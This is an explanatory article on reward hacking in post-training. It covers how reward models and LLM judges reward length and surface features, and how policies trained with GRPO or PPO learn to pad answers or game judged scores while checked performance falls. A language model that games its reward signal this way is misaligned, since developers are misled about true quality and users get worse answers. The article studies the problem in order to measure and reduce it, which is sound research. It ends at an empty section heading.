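# How Language Models Learn to Exploit Length, Formatting and Style When Model Judges Grade Them

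## How does a model's judgement of an answer become a training signal?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape how it answers people in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of prompts, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A program can score arithmetic or computer code by checking the result. Another model usually scores answers that a program can't check this way, such as a condolence letter or medical advice.

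That other model, the *model judge*, reads an answer and returns a number. The number depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on its *surface features*: its length, the number of headers and bullet points, and how certain it sounds. Training uses only this number, so if longer answers score higher, the policy gradually learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are better.

### Where the score comes from

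The oldest kind of model judge in common use is the *reward model*. People, or increasingly other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and fit it to these comparisons. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

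$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins about 88%. The fitting minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the data, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's (Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

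The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and that amount can differ between prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons. Suppose the winning answers in the data are mostly the more thorough ones, and thorough answers are mostly long. A reward model that credits thoroughness and one that credits word count will fit the data about equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which one the developers have.

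An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to compare or grade answers, so it needs no such fitting. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. They list accuracy, depth and level of detail among the factors to consider, but also include the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Following both instructions can be difficult, since depth and detail take words. LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's under a cent. Developers can use the verdicts to label comparisons for a reward model, or train on them directly. In one set of runs in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained directly on the verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled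 to lie between 0 and 1, served as the reward.

Their main proposal was a *rubric reward*. A strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and an LLM judge decides which of them an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, but another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which the judge can assess only by impression.

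A *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises as a stand-in for true quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rubric total the proxy objective of training, and the term also fits the scores from reward models and plain LLM judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on rubric-based training usually relies on a single judge model and treats the choice as an implementation detail. Any quirk of that model can then affect every reward in the training run.

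### How a score changes the policy

Many recent experiments with model judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which says how far its score lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the group:

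$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The algorithm makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A positive advantage means only that the answer scored above the group mean (*OR Else*, 2026), so a poor answer becomes more probable when the other answers in its group score worse. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the argument or padding. GRPO's loss can also favour longer responses for reasons unrelated to the judge.

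Other methods use the same scores differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, compares an answer's score with a second trained network's prediction instead of a group average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so a judge's bias enters through the labels. Best-of-N selection samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

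A policy that chases a score without restraint can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually charge it for moving away from the model it started from. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the old model would hardly ever have written. The number $\beta$ sets the price. This objective has an exact solution,

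$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which says that every answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets the top-scoring answers take over. The penalty limits distance and carries no information about whether the direction is a good one.

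### Quality, bias and noise

A simple decomposition helps in seeing what can go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} \;=\; \text{true quality} \;+\; \text{bias} \;+\; \text{noise}.$$

Bias is what the judge adds to or subtracts from the score for features other than quality, and noise is random error in the grading. Under one definition, *reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the bias term on average while true quality stays the same or falls. Loosely, the proxy reward rises but the answers don't improve.

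Independent noise in a judge's scores makes training less efficient, while bias can push it in the wrong direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the scores. If quality and noise have equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score. The difference between noise and bias matters for model judges because Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-generated preference data have low noise and high bias.

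Suppose a policy writes four answers with true quality 7, 6, 6 and 5 and lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The judge scores each answer at its true quality plus one point per hundred words, with no random error. The average score is 8.5.

| Answer | True quality | Words | Judge's score | Distance from average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 100 | 8 | −0.5 | less probable |
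| B | 6 | 200 | 8 | −0.5 | less probable |
| C | 6 | 300 | 9 | +0.5 | more probable |
| D | 5 | 400 | 9 | +0.5 | more probable |

Training discourages A, the best answer, and reinforces D, the worst. Best-of-N selection would do no better here, since it would keep C or D.

The outcome depends on how large the bias is relative to the differences in quality. If the bias were halved, to half a point per hundred words, the scores would be 7.5, 7, 7.5 and 7. Training would then reinforce A and C, whose average quality of 6.5 is above the group's average of 6, so the policy would improve despite the biased judge. Bias affects the policy only when it varies between answers to the same prompt, because the algorithm subtracts the average score, which cancels any bonus that all four answers share.

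Small biases are not always harmless, though. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in the table is 0.5, so the advantages come out as −1 and +1. Four equally good answers with scores of 8.00, 8.00, 8.01 and 8.01 would get exactly the same advantages. Where the policy's answers hardly differ in quality, a faint liking for length can decide the whole update. (Some later variants of GRPO drop the division.)

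The KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't reverse it. If the starting policy gives each of the four answers in the table a probability of one quarter and $\beta=1$, the formula for the exact solution lowers A and B to about 13% each and raises C and D to about 37% each. The average score rises from 8.5 to 8.73 and the average length from 250 to 296 words, while average true quality falls from 6 to 5.77. With a penalty ten times as strong, length rises only to 255 words and quality falls only to 5.98.

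### Measuring a judge and measuring a policy

A researcher can estimate the judge's one point per hundred words without training anything, by collecting a fixed set of answers, holding quality as constant as possible, and measuring how the score changes with length. That estimate may not predict how a policy behaves after it is optimised against the judge, because the trained policy produces a different distribution of answers from the fixed set, and the judge may behave differently on them. Lamparth and colleagues call this the "measurement-versus-optimization gap".

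Gao and colleagues studied how a reward model's score diverges from true quality under optimisation. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies with PPO and best-of-N selection. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The proxy did not change during optimisation, so its accuracy on a fixed test set was the same when optimisation helped as when it did harm, and that accuracy alone could not have been used to decide when to stop.

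A KL penalty did not rescue these runs. It acted much like stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their models were of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their account the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

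$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further movement buys nothing and risks over-optimising against the proxy. More data help, but slowly: taken at face value, doubling the gain in the data-limited case means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

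A judge's ranking of a set of answers does not by itself determine the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can order every pair the same way and still produce different policies, because the exact solution depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the four-answer example with $\beta=1$, doubling the judge's scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but true quality would end at 5.62 instead of 5.77.

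A judge's bias may never show up in the policy. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in an LLM judge, a bonus for a particular feature of the answer, and trained a small policy against that judge in eight combinations of bias and task. In two of the eight, the policy did not take up the rewarded behaviour during the run. They guess that the behaviour was too rare in the policy's own answers on those tasks. That would fit with GRPO, which can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled.

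## Do model judges prefer longer answers?

Early tests found that model judges did prefer longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to pick the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Reward models showed the same preference. For *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 write ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the same questions, then scored them with ten reward models in common use at the time. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They attribute this to the training data. In 14 public preference datasets, the answers that annotators chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected.

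Tests from 2025 and 2026 no longer show the same length preference in all judges. Some judges still strongly favour longer answers, some hardly respond to length, and several recent reward models score long answers lower.

### Padding an answer and cutting one short

*Judging the Judges* measured five LLM judges' preference for longer answers with two sets of answer pairs. For the expansion test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs, each with a base answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The judge could pick either answer or call a tie. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1, and a judge unaffected by length would score about zero. The truncation test used 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better, because the shorter one was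 a copy of a thorough answer (485 words on average) cut off at a sentence boundary after about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, reasoning and rubric prompt | Picks the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
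| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation test can't distinguish a judge that rewards completeness from one that merely counts words, since both would do well on it, but it is useful alongside the padding score. GPT-4o and Claude gave no credit for filler under the plain prompt and still chose the complete answer nearly every time, which rules out a simple preference for short answers.

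The negative scores are weak evidence that the judges prefer shorter answers, though. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more verdicts than the longer one, and −0.04 means it won two more. The pairs also don't consistently test padding, because in 16 of them the text that Gemini wrote as an expansion was shorter than the base. The scoring uses actual length, so it counts the base as the longer answer in those pairs.

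The third column of the table may matter more to a developer. It shows results for a prompt that has the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. The judge also sees each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie. GPT-4o's measured length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28, and Claude's changed sign. A length bias measured under one grading prompt may therefore not hold under another, even with the same model.

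The measured preference for length also depends on the kind of test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The judges included all five in the table and leading models from early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. It was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown the strongest preference for padding.

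The two results can both be right. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be more thorough or it may ramble, and these differences can hide a judge's preference for length. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that adding words to a given answer wouldn't change its score. And if the longer answers in the set are better, even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate with length. Norman and colleagues also used a single grading prompt, and they limit their finding to it.

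With news summaries, judges did seem to prefer longer answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the models had to rewrite until each summary was about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one's share fell to 57%. Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. The length limit removed coverage along with words, so the 17-point drop doesn't necessarily measure the size of the bias.

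### Right answers that lose for being long

Length is easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because a short solution and a long one can reach the same correct result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model make 100 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words), then had the same model write a longer version of the correct one (477 words). Five reward models scored all three texts. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

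| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa has an extreme preference for longer answers. It can't tell right from wrong when solutions are of similar length, so its 84% accuracy when the correct solution is verbose mostly reflects that preference. The four newer models can tell right from wrong, but they become less accurate when the correct solution is longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy drops by 25 points, and on about 44% of problems it scores a wrong solution of ordinary length above a correct but wordy one.

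Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curation. DeBERTa is a different and much older architecture, and nobody trained the same model with and without the curation. A small model also wrote the verbose solutions, and it may have introduced mistakes while padding them.

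A reward model that penalises padding in mathematics can still favour longer answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a varied test set for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). A developer looking only at that correlation would conclude that the model mildly favours long answers, and would miss that it scores some wordy correct solutions below wrong ones.

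Fein and colleagues hold that length should not affect a reward model's score when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. They don't ask the model to ignore length everywhere, and a reader may well prefer the shorter of two correct solutions.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

Outside mathematics, the extra words often carry something that the reader wants. Hu and colleagues build their explanation of length bias on this. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts and add them:

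$$\text{quality} \;\propto\; \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}.$$

*Desirability* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer regardless of its length, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer adds to what the question already contains. In this account, longer answers win more often mainly because they have more information mass.

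Experiments tested the idea by trying to vary one part while holding the other steady, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. GPT-4 compared each altered answer with its ordinary answer, so a 50% win rate means no overall preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, although a judge that simply counted words would have preferred the tripled answer. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones, and their win rate was far below 50%.

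With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers won 66% of the time and concise ones 16%. When humans judged the same comparisons, the figures were 62% and 11%, so people shared most of GPT-4's preference for detail. When Hu and colleagues asked for answers in fixed length bands, the win rate rose from 21% at about 150 words to 71% at about 700, then fell to 67% at about 900.

This is good evidence that length influences model judges partly through content. It is weaker evidence that information mass is a component of quality, because Hu and colleagues assume that quality is a sum that includes it, and their entropy measure counts information whether or not anyone asked for it. One of their examples is a request to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words over one about a third as long, while people chose the shorter one.

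A more informative answer can also mislead a judge about correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare answers to questions about images. In 32% of the pairs in one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong one, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time on that benchmark. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges were largely rewarding information, which the original benchmark had concealed because its more informative answers were usually correct.

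Whether extra information is welcome depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, distinguish *length-sensitive* questions, where people want a fuller answer, from *length-neutral* questions, where they want a brief answer. Their examples are a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old and a question about what gives garlic its spice.

An ordinary reward model trained on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open questions, disagreed with the human choice on 19% of the length-sensitive comparisons and 64% of the length-neutral ones. Two reward models built to ignore length disagreed on less than 40% of the length-neutral comparisons but about 45% of the length-sensitive ones. Their overall accuracy was 59% and 58%, compared with 62% for the ordinary model, because removing the effect of length altogether also removed some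 of what people were judging by.

The experiment supports the distinction less well than the examples do. Bu and colleagues called a comparison length-sensitive if the annotator had chosen the longer answer and length-neutral if the annotator had chosen the shorter one, rather than sorting the questions by their content. A reward model that favors longer answers will by definition do badly on the length-neutral group, and an annotator may have picked a short answer only because the long one contained a mistake. Their analysis of Reddit forums on academic life, cooking, baking and law supports the distinction better, because the link between human ratings and length varied from forum to forum.

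### What a test of length bias has to hold fixed

A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a bias, since the extra length may be justified. A fair definition of length bias is how much a judge's score changes with the number of words when the question, the answer's correctness and its useful information stay the same. Formatting and the order of presentation must also stay the same, since both can sway a judge.

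Few collections of real answers meet these conditions. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses a common shortcut, which is to take the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and subtract its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A positive difference indicates a bias toward longer answers, and a negative one indicates a bias toward shorter answers. Calculated from Bu and colleagues' figures, the difference is +45 percentage points for the ordinary reward model and −6 and −7 for the two that were built to ignore length. The measure requires every pair to have a better answer, but it doesn't require the two groups of pairs to be equally hard to judge. If the better answer is less obvious in the pairs where it is shorter, an unbiased judge will also get a positive result.

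In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct the answer pairs themselves. They start from a correct answer, plant one error in a second version, and then pad only the faulty version to about twice its length. They give a judge credit only if it picks the correct answer both before and after the padding. They argue that pairs from two different models are unsuitable for this test because the answers already differ in style and the human label reflects those differences.

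On the full set of 2,092 items, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of the conditions tested. On the 245 items that at least one judge got wrong, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart in their resistance to padding. Choosing items by the judges' errors inflates that gap. Still, a bias would be expected to change the verdict on close calls like these.

A test that holds the content fixed still needs a baseline for how often an unbiased judge would choose the longer answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argue for using the rate at which people prefer the longer version of the same pairs, rather than an even split. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in wordiness, and found that model judges preferred the wordier version 60% of the time. By their standard, this would not be a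 bias if people preferred it equally often, but length was one of the two features on which the verdicts of the LLM judges in their study differed most from the human majority.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also measures length bias relative to human raters. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than the raters did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less. When the raters called a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time, ranging from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish.

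The human rate is a hard standard for most of these judges to meet, but it is still lenient because people can mistake length for effort or knowledge. A judge that matched human raters exactly would still reward padding that misleads people. If Hu and colleagues are right about the preference datasets, reward models learned the bias from human choices.

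## Do models trained against these judges write longer answers, and is the judge the cause?

Policies trained against model judges often write longer answers than they did before, though some judges make answers shorter. In one well-known experiment, answers more than doubled in length. The judge's scores usually explain much of the growth, but not always all of it, because the training algorithm can also favour long answers, even when a program does the grading instead of a model.

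### How much of the reward gain was length?

Early papers on reinforcement learning from human preferences noticed that answers got longer during training, but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the growth directly in *A Long Way to Go*. They started from versions of Llama-7B that could already follow instructions, and used three sets of comparisons between answers. In WebGPT, people made the comparisons. Stack contains answers to technical questions on StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, prompted to make one helpful and the other unhelpful. For each set, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy against it.

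Answers grew in all three settings. To estimate how much of the rise in reward came from this growth, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences is the *non-length reward gain*:

$$\text{NRG}=\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big),$$

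where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$ and $w_b$ is the bucket's share of all the answers. Suppose short answers always score 1 and long ones 2, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the non-length gain is zero, because no answer scores better than others of its own length did before.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
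|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough because few answers after training were as short as the old ones, so few length buckets held answers from both policies. A KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the non-length share was then 15%. Stack's share may be high partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

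The measure also can't separate padding from useful detail, since a gain from fuller coverage still counts as length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The reward peaks when an answer is exactly $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives each resulting policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The policy's average answer length in tokens is in brackets.

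| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A policy trained on length alone did about as well as one trained on a reward model. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour length, which would make every policy in the table look better. But a simple preference for longer text can't explain the whole pattern, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than PPO with the length reward and won only about half the time.

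Their explanation is that repetitive filler would move the policy far from the starting model, so the policy incurs a smaller KL penalty if it reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. The RLCD run fits this explanation, because without the penalty its answers were much longer and the advantage over the starting model nearly vanished.

The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward models added little beyond what a length target could supply, but it doesn't show that the annotators cared only about length. On WebGPT, using the reward model instead of a length target added two percentage points and nearly doubled the number of tokens.

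### Why the evidence points to the reward model

The growth could have come from the reward model or from PPO, so Singhal and colleagues intervened on both. In PPO, they strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and left long answers out of the updates. With the length penalty, the reward rose during training only on RLCD, and with long answers left out, it rose only on WebGPT. The three changes that let the reward rise on WebGPT cut the average length there from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. Across the datasets, however, answers were always longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO.

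The reward models' scores tracked length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. The length bias in the preference data was much weaker, with the longer answer preferred in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their most confident predictions tended to follow length even when they were wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy, length-biased examples had a disproportionate effect.

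The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that removed comparisons from Stack until longer answers won and lost equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO against the new reward model shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. Both runs used the same algorithm and starting policy, so the reward model must have caused the difference.

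That was the only clear success. Balancing RLCD left the correlation at 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model matched the human choice only 53% of the time, barely above chance, which suggests that the original had mostly learned to score length.

The exact solution of the training objective shows how a slight lean in the data can turn into large growth. Suppose a reward model adds $a$ points per token, and the starting policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Weighting each answer by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ then raises the average length by

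$$\Delta=\frac{a\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

If the reward rises by one point per hundred tokens, answer length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and $\beta=0.5$, the average answer gains 50 tokens. The average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers affects this growth only through the slope $a$ that the reward model learns. A weaker KL penalty multiplies the effect of any slope.

### Longer answers under newer judges

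Llama-7B and its reward models are now very old, but a strong recent judge produced the same kind of growth. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat, and varied the source of the reward. In one condition, GPT-5 scored every answer. In another, called RLAR, a language model chose a scoring tool for each prompt, such as a program that checks a mathematical result or an existing reward model for chat.

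Feng and colleagues report that policies trained on GPT-5's scores wrote about 30% more than RLAR policies, which learned partly from rules. Their table of average lengths implies a larger difference, 43% with Llama and 48% with Qwen. The 30% figure is closer to the GPT-5 policies' increase over the original models, which was 33% with Llama and 37% with Qwen.

The longer answers didn't score higher on every task. On grade-school mathematics, where a program checks the answer, the GPT-5-trained Qwen scored 92.0 and the RLAR-trained one 93.7. In chat, the GPT-5-trained model led 78.3 to 74.8, but GPT-5 also graded that test, so the model may have learned what raises GPT-5's scores.

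Four other model judges in the same experiment all made Llama's answers shorter than before training. Two also shortened Qwen's answers, while the other two lengthened them by 7% and 12%. The shortening fits the finding that several newer reward models give wordy answers lower scores. But some of it may have happened because training damaged the model, not because the model learned to be brief. Training with one of these judges lowered Llama's score on grade-school mathematics from 60.5 to 11.3.

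### When judged scores rise and checked scores fall

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts covering instruction following, writing and decisions. They did this mainly to test a method of length control, but for comparison they also ran ordinary training with no length term, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. They tested the trained models on difficult prompts and creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and on IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check.

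| | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | GLM-4.7-Flash before | GLM-4.7-Flash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 3,792 | 4,207 | 6,571 | 7,199 |
| Difficult prompts (judged) | 15.6 | 21.0 | 28.3 | 60.2 |
| Creative writing (judged) | 16.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (checked) | 29.2 | 26.9 | 53.0 | 40.1 |

Token counts rose by only about a tenth, but they include the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so they don't measure how much the answer itself grew. Judged scores rose sharply while GLM lost 13 points on IFBench.

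These results show that a policy can score higher with a judge while following checkable instructions less well, but they don't rule out a real improvement in quality. A story can get better and still break a formatting rule, and GPT-4.1 did not supply the training reward. It may share some preferences with the model that did, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Length probably did not cause the decline either. Weng and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with two other rewards, one based on rubrics and one on an overall score from an LLM judge. Answers grew by similar amounts, 9% and 12%, but IFBench scores rose to 33.1 and 32.9. Qwen's decline therefore came from training with the original reward model, not from longer output or open-ended training in general. They did not run this comparison on GLM, so the cause of its larger decline is less certain. The two rewards that raised IFBench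 scores also improved creative writing much less, with final scores of 28.9 and 23.5, compared with 48.2 for the original reward model.

The judged gains did not require the extra length either, because Weng and colleagues' length-control method kept nearly all of them with about a third fewer tokens.

### A judge that makes answers shorter

Changing the reward can easily make models trained against a judge write shorter answers, so the algorithm is a less likely cause of longer ones. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stop making unsupported factual claims. Their strictest reward gave an answer 1 point if an LLM judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 if it found any.

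Under such a reward, each additional sentence lowers the chance of earning the point. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer earns the point 77% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36%. The reward gives no credit for what the longer answer adds. In early runs with a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, answer length dropped sharply within a few steps, and the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

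They also trained policies on rubrics that listed the information each answer should contain. The algorithm, prompts and starting models stayed the same. The table gives the average number of factual claims per answer, with the proportion of fully supported answers in brackets.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 (21%) | 19.4 (21%) |
| Factual support only | 11.7 (41%) | 8.6 (51%) |
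| Half support, half rubric coverage | 23.0 (26%) | 17.3 (50%) |
| Rubric coverage only | 36.0 (10%) | 34.5 (15%) |

By changing only the reward, Wang, Yang and colleagues cut the number of claims by more than half in one case and more than doubled it in another. The number of claims reflects how much content an answer contains, though it is not the same as length. This is stronger evidence that the reward is a cause than growth in a single run, where other things change at the same time.

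As the answers got shorter, their coverage of the rubric's points fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.16 on the DeepSeek model. Rewards can therefore push a policy to say too little as well as too much.

### Can the algorithm lengthen answers by itself?

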